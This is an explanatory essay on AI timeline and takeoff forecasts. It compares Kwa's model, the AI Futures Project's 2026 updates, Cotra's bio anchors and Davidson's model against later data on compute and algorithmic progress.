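Kwa cut the number of inputs from 33 to 8 and removed the time horizon. His model uses f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which he put at 25% to 50% in January 2026. That gives people 1 / (1 − f), or 1.3 to 2, times as much labour for each remaining task. The share follows an S-curve in effective compute E:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Going from automating 20% of tasks to 99% takes a 396^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the increase could be 3.9 to 10.9 orders of magnitude. Kwa's model doesn't rely on brain comparisons or time horizons, but the increase it implies is about as uncertain as Davidson's effective FLOP gap, which ranged from about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude.

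Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. The factors that delay that date most are slow automation and new ideas quickly becoming harder to find. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

That claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Kwa reached it by trying variations of his own model and the AI Futures Model, and he spent only about 15 hours building and writing up his model. Lifland replied that the model seemed "implausibly confident" in 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

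Some of Kwa's choices make his forecast later. In his model, AI never automates every task, and its abilities don't accelerate on their own as they can in the AI Futures Model. But he also assumes that extra compute can make up for scarce labour more easily, which makes the forecast earlier. He doesn't model research taste separately, so he treats the result as a timeline, not a forecast of takeoff.

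### The 2026 updates

New evidence had a larger effect in early 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

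A mid-2026 update made the forecasts slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project now estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder in three ways, from time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI). The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue keeps growing exponentially with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points.

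The uplift method gets the most weight. In its simple form, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. With these values, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon of 125 years, but estimates of it still vary widely. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs, the automated coder would be 44 months away if current uplift is 1.04x and 13 months away if it is 4x. These figures support the doubt Lifland expressed in his exchange with Kwa that uplift data would narrow the forecast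 much.

### Results that measure different things

The dates from these models are hard to compare because each model predicts a different event.

| Model | Event | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| GATE | AI automates all economically useful tasks, including physical ones | 2034 |
| *AI 2027* model | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
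| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| Kwa's model | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |

A superhuman coder is harder to achieve than an automated coder because it must also be very fast and cheap. An automated coder might still leave people to choose the experiments, while the event Kwa forecasts includes automating that work. The two forecasts that fall between late 2030 and 2032 therefore agree less closely than they seem to.

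Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Since the mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should expect later dates than the project gives, even if they accept all its inputs.

Takeoff lengths are even easier to confuse, because models use different start and end points. The Full Takeoff Model gives a median of about three years from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. With Lifland's inputs, the December version of the AI Futures Model gives a median of about five years from an automated coder to superintelligence. The longer figure isn't evidence for a slower takeoff, because it includes progress well beyond human level.

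### Combining models

Once several models forecast the same event, a forecaster can combine them in a weighted mixture. If F1, F2 and F3 are the probabilities that three models give to the event happening by year t, the combined probability is

F(t) = w1 × F1(t) + w2 × F2(t) + w3 × F3(t)

The weights w add up to 1 and represent how much the forecaster trusts each model. For example, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on probabilities of 70%, 60% and 40% give a combined probability of 61%. Each forecaster at the AI Futures Project chose separate weights for the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods.

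A mixture of models gives a wider forecast when the models disagree. Suppose two equally weighted models have means of 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. The standard deviation of the mixture is √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 years, because each mean is 5 years from the combined mean of 2035. If both models had a mean of 2030, the mixture's standard deviation would still be 4 years, so agreement alone doesn't make a mixture narrower than the models in it.

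A forecaster could instead treat the models as separate measurements of the same date and average them. The average of n equally uncertain estimates has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × c) / n

where σ is the standard deviation of each estimate's error and c is the correlation between the errors. If three estimates each have a standard deviation of 3 years, their average has one of 1.7 years when the errors are independent, but 2.8 years when the correlation is 0.8. Three estimates that closely related are worth barely more than one.

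Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. A slight increase was right, because the agreement is weak evidence. All three methods use the same projected growth in compute and the same equations for research, and the same people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

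GATE and the Full Takeoff Model also share inputs. Both take their training requirement from Cotra, and GATE takes its returns to hardware research from Davidson. If Cotra's estimate is too high, both models forecast AGI too late, so agreement between them would not be evidence for her estimate. Kwa based his equations on the AI Futures Model and chose inputs partly by looking at other timelines models. Comparing his model with the AI Futures Model can show whether the latter's extra detail matters, but not whether the assumptions they share are true.

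### Adjusting the result by judgement

Forecasters also adjust a model's output for what it leaves out. Lifland pushes his dates later because the model may contain unknown mistakes and leaves out data shortages. He did the same with the *AI 2027* model, and by December 2025 he thought his later date looked better than the model's. That is only one case, and he makes a smaller adjustment now because he considers the new model better tested.

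Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He then reweighted the simulation runs to match. If the reweighting used only those two dates, runs that produce an automated coder before 2030 would count about six-sevenths as much as they did originally, those that produce one between 2030 and 2035 about the same, and later ones about twice as much.

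In each run, Halstead capped the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. The caps allow for AI speeding up chip research and production, which the model omits. A seven-year run keeps its length half the time, and otherwise drops to five or two years. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the equations leave out.

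## How the 2020 and 2023 forecasts compare with later data

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both rest on growth rates that can be checked against later data, though their dates for AGI can't be checked yet. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that they expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, and that it grew about 10.7x. Alexander credits the comparison to John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. Crox's own summary gives different figures, with expected growth of 2.5x and actual growth of about 12x.

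The two measured figures are close because both multiply growth in physical training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander multiplies 3.6x by 3.0x, and Crox multiplies roughly 4x by 3x. By coincidence, Cotra and Davidson also assumed growth of 3.6x, but for physical compute and algorithms together. Physical compute here covers spending, the price of compute and the length of training runs. Cotra and Davidson both ignored the length of training runs.

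The assumed figures differ more. Crox's 2.5x describes the early years of Davidson's model. In those years, the share of world output spent on computing chips grows by 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest training run by 55%, and world output by 3%, so spending on the largest run grows 1.9x a year. Better algorithms raise that figure by about 23%, and cheaper compute raises it by a smaller amount. The 3.6x is close to what Cotra assumed for the early 2020s. She expected the most expensive run to cost $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 2.2x a year. Cheaper compute and better algorithms each multiply that by about 1.3, for a total of 3.7x.

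Training GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP, so a requirement of 1e35 FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away in 2020. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at each rate.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 30 |
| 3.6x a year | 22 |
| 10.7x a year | 12 |
| 12x a year | 11 |

Cotra's median was around 2050 instead of 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025, doubling about every two years until 2040.

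### Which input was wrong

Alexander attributes the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress, which the forecasters put at 30% a year and Epoch AI puts at 200%. If algorithms account for a factor of 1.3 in the assumed 3.6x annual growth, physical compute accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate shortens the 22 years to 13, while correcting only physical compute shortens them to 18, so the algorithmic estimate explains more of the error.

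More recent data make physical compute look like a bigger part of the error. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. The growth in costs already includes the effect of longer training runs, because running the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

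But comparing only growth rates is a little unfair to Cotra, who started from a higher level because she thought companies had already done larger training runs than they had published. At her optimistic 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, with the price halving every 2.5 years, her billion-dollar run in 2025 would have used about 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26. She was nearly right about how much physical compute developers would use, so most of the error in effective compute by 2025 came from algorithms.

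Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She also cited a halving time of about 13 months for software that solves optimisation problems, and Paul Christiano's recollection of a 2013 survey of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

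She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can measure progress on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction, which explains part of the error. Keeping a halving time of 16 months (1.7x a year) would have reduced the 22 years only to 18, not 12. Alexander thinks the bigger problem was that matching AlexNet was an easy target, and efficiency improves faster on hard ones.

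The estimate of 3x a year that replaced Cotra's is much less certain than the spending figures. If Whitfill's correction for selection bias is right and the true rate is 1.13x, the measured 10.7x falls to about 4.1x. Cotra's growth rate would then be roughly correct, and something else would have to explain why AI has improved so quickly.

### Hobbhahn and Nostalgebraist

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) wanted Cotra to replace her single values for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency with distributions that change over time. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis of such distributions could have identified algorithmic progress as crucial.

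A distribution over the rate of algorithmic progress might have included 3x a year, but it would have had to be wider than Cotra's sources suggested. The fastest halving time among them, 13 months, is equivalent to only 1.9x a year. Combined with 2.8x a year for physical compute, that rate covers 12 orders of magnitude in about 17 years. To put any probability on 3x, Cotra would have needed to allow for the possibility that all her sources were unrepresentative of frontier AI.

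Hobbhahn kept single values in his version of the model, then added the uncertainty they left out by judgement. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or grows 1.5x to 1.7x a year. This is closer to the measured rate than Cotra's estimate, but only about half of it. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computing speed, while Cotra assumed ten times the brain's speed. In her formula, that change alone lowers the neural network anchors by about 2.7 OOMs. His median was 2036, compared with about 2052 for hers.

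He expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, which was his only disagreement with her that pushed the date later. He withdrew it in 2023 after realising he had ignored the lower-precision arithmetic and specialised circuits that AI chips use. By then he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2030.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued instead that Cotra's forecast, for all the model's elaborate detail, depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. If it does, developers can eventually afford almost any training run, even a simulation of evolution. He mentioned only in passing that her forecast for algorithmic progress was based mostly on one study of image classifiers.

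Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from it. He thinks Nostalgebraist was right that the result depended on one or two weakly supported inputs, but wrong about which. However, which input matters depends on the date. A hardware price that halves every 2.5 years contributes only about 1.2 OOMs by 2030 but almost 10 by 2100. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore stronger against Cotra's late-century forecasts than against an AGI date in the 2030s.

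### What the superforecasters would have changed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a check on whether other forecasters would have chosen better inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model but kept her distribution for the training requirement, because the tournament had no question about it. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

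The table compares doubling and halving times in years. Cotra's figures are for 2025 onwards, and the last column uses Epoch AI's measured growth rates.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Cost of the largest training run doubles | 2.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| Compute needed halves as algorithms improve | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

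With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The median is about 2065 with their most aggressive inputs and after 2100 with their most conservative ones. The probability that developers could afford the necessary compute by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%.

Spending made the biggest difference between the superforecasters' forecast and Cotra's. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was already higher. They also expected the cost to double every 8.4 years, reaching only about $300 million in 2050. Many of them had estimated current costs and added a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies would pay for a transformative model. Some forecasters also relied on old hardware data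 and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

The forecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, although their question covered only image classification up to 2030. Hadshar found that lengthening their halving time, as Cotra had done with hers, made little difference to the result.

The recent data are weaker evidence against the long-run forecasts than they may appear in the table. If the cost of a training run started at $1 billion and grew 3.5x a year, it would equal today's world output in about nine years. Spending growth therefore has to slow eventually, and nobody yet knows whether Cotra's figure for the rest of the century is too low.

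The superforecasters disagreed with Cotra's model as well as some of her inputs. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI is available by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year, would arrive by then, and a 13% chance for AGI. The disagreement over growth rates therefore explains only part of why their timelines were longer than Cotra's.

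### Rerunning Davidson's model

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, whose original settings give full automation around 2040.

He first changed the growth rates. He raised growth in the share of chips used for the largest training run from 55% to 150% a year, and growth in inputs to hardware research from 1% to 14%. He also made research inputs for software grow 2.4x a year. With Davidson's returns of 1.25, software then improves by 2.4^1.25, or about 3x a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms.

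The second change lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP. Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had been trained with about 1e27 effective FLOP, the compute they would have needed with 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes about 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Extrapolating from 2.5% to all tasks gives the lower requirement.

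| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| New growth rates | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Measurements support only part of the first change. The estimate of physical compute growth comes from records of chips and training runs, but Crox chose the 2.4x for software research to make the output match. The second change rests mostly on judgement. His evidence for the 2.5% included a METR benchmark on which AI systems roughly matched human researchers given about four hours, and interviews in which researchers disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admitted the figure was hard to ground in data. For some of the models, he also had to infer effective compute from the prices their developers charged.

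Crox built three scenarios in a spreadsheet, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and settled on a mean of 2030. This is the date Alexander quotes, and it is not a direct output of the model. In the central scenario, Crox slowed compute growth as training runs became too expensive, and left out most of the feedback from automated research until the final year.

A wider gap brings AGI forward in Davidson's model but delays it in Crox's, because Crox holds today's AI capabilities fixed instead of the requirement for AGI. His scenarios use distances of 4.5, 6 and 8 orders of magnitude from 1% to full automation. At 12x a year, the longest distance takes about three years more to cover than the shortest.

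The length of takeoff changes much less than the arrival date. The period from the wake-up to full automation shrinks from about four years to two or three, while full automation comes more than a decade earlier. Most of the error in the arrival date came from growth before takeoff, so we learn little about the speed of takeoff by correcting it.

### Signs of acceleration by late 2026

In Davidson's simulation, AI progress does not speed up much until about two years before full automation. Crox's central scenario is similar. AI can do more than 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, but overall progress hardly accelerates until it can do more than 80%. The model therefore predicts a steady trend in 2026 whether full automation comes in late 2028 or in 2040, so observing that trend is evidence only against a takeoff that is nearly over.

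The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166, and was ahead in mathematics but not in software engineering. This matters for takeoff because much of AI research is software engineering.

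The index can also be used as a rough check on growth in effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* equates a 2.7x increase in effective compute with a gain of about 6.5 points on the index. A gain of 14 points a year therefore implies growth of about 8.6x a year, much closer to the measured 10.7x than to the 3.6x that Cotra and Davidson assumed.

Time horizons also began growing faster around 2024. Alexander links this to test-time compute, the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering. A single change that coincides with a new method is poor evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. If AI were causing a sustained acceleration, the doubling time should keep getting shorter. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of the doubling time in early 2026, but one revision isn't enough to tell whether this is another one-time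 change or a continuing trend.

Reports of how much AI helps the people who build it are more direct evidence, but they conflict. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, while METR's range is 1.04x to 1.2x. If compute for experiments is fixed, labour and compute have equal weights, and ρ is −0.5, the fourfold gain makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and METR's range makes it only 1.02 to 1.09 times as fast. Davidson expected research to be 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast at the start of takeoff. Anthropic's figure would mean its research has reached that level, while METR's would mean takeoff is still some way off.

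The index's steady rise fits the lower estimates better. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they contribute about 7 of the points the index gains each year. Making research 1.8 times as fast should eventually add almost 6 more points a year, which would be easy to see. The evidence isn't decisive, because the reported gains are recent and new ideas take time to reach released models. Harder research problems could also hide some of the speed-up.

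Investment has grown faster than Davidson assumed even for the period after the wake-up, when he had world spending on AI compute doubling about every three years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Each dollar buys 1.49x as much performance as the year before, so spending on these chips must be growing about 1.7x a year, doubling roughly every 16 months. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing faster still at Anthropic (4x a year) and OpenAI (3x), although these totals include serving customers and running experiments as well as training.

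Hardware supply may limit how fast takeoff could go. Growth in newly sold computing power has slowed from about 6x a year in 2023, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A takeoff of less than a year would have to rely mainly on better software and on chips already installed or on their way. But software can get much more out of those chips. Over one recent year, Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6x.

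### Inputs that the new data narrow

The growth rate of physical training compute is now known fairly well, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 4x to 6x a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, that uncertainty changes the time to cross 12 orders of magnitude by only about a year and a half. Estimates of algorithmic progress still range from Whitfill's 1.13x a year to Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year for all of training. If physical compute grows 5x a year, crossing 12 orders of magnitude would take 16 years at the low estimate and 7 years at the high one.

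The data also raise the lower bound on the training requirement, by an amount that depends on the same uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. Grok 4 was trained with 5e26 FLOP and was not AGI. If algorithms improved 3x a year for five years, that is equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. At 1.13x a year, the lower bound is only about 9e26 FLOP and rules out little. At 10x a year, it is 5e31 FLOP, which is also above the median of the short-horizon anchor.

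The new data don't narrow the effective FLOP gap, and Crox had to take its size from Davidson's original guess.

Even if 3x a year is the correct rate of algorithmic progress, the returns to research are also uncertain. Crox explains that rate with returns of 1.25 and research inputs growing 2.4x a year, but returns of 0.8 and inputs growing 3.9x a year would explain it equally well. Fully automated software research would accelerate only in the first case, because acceleration requires returns above 1.
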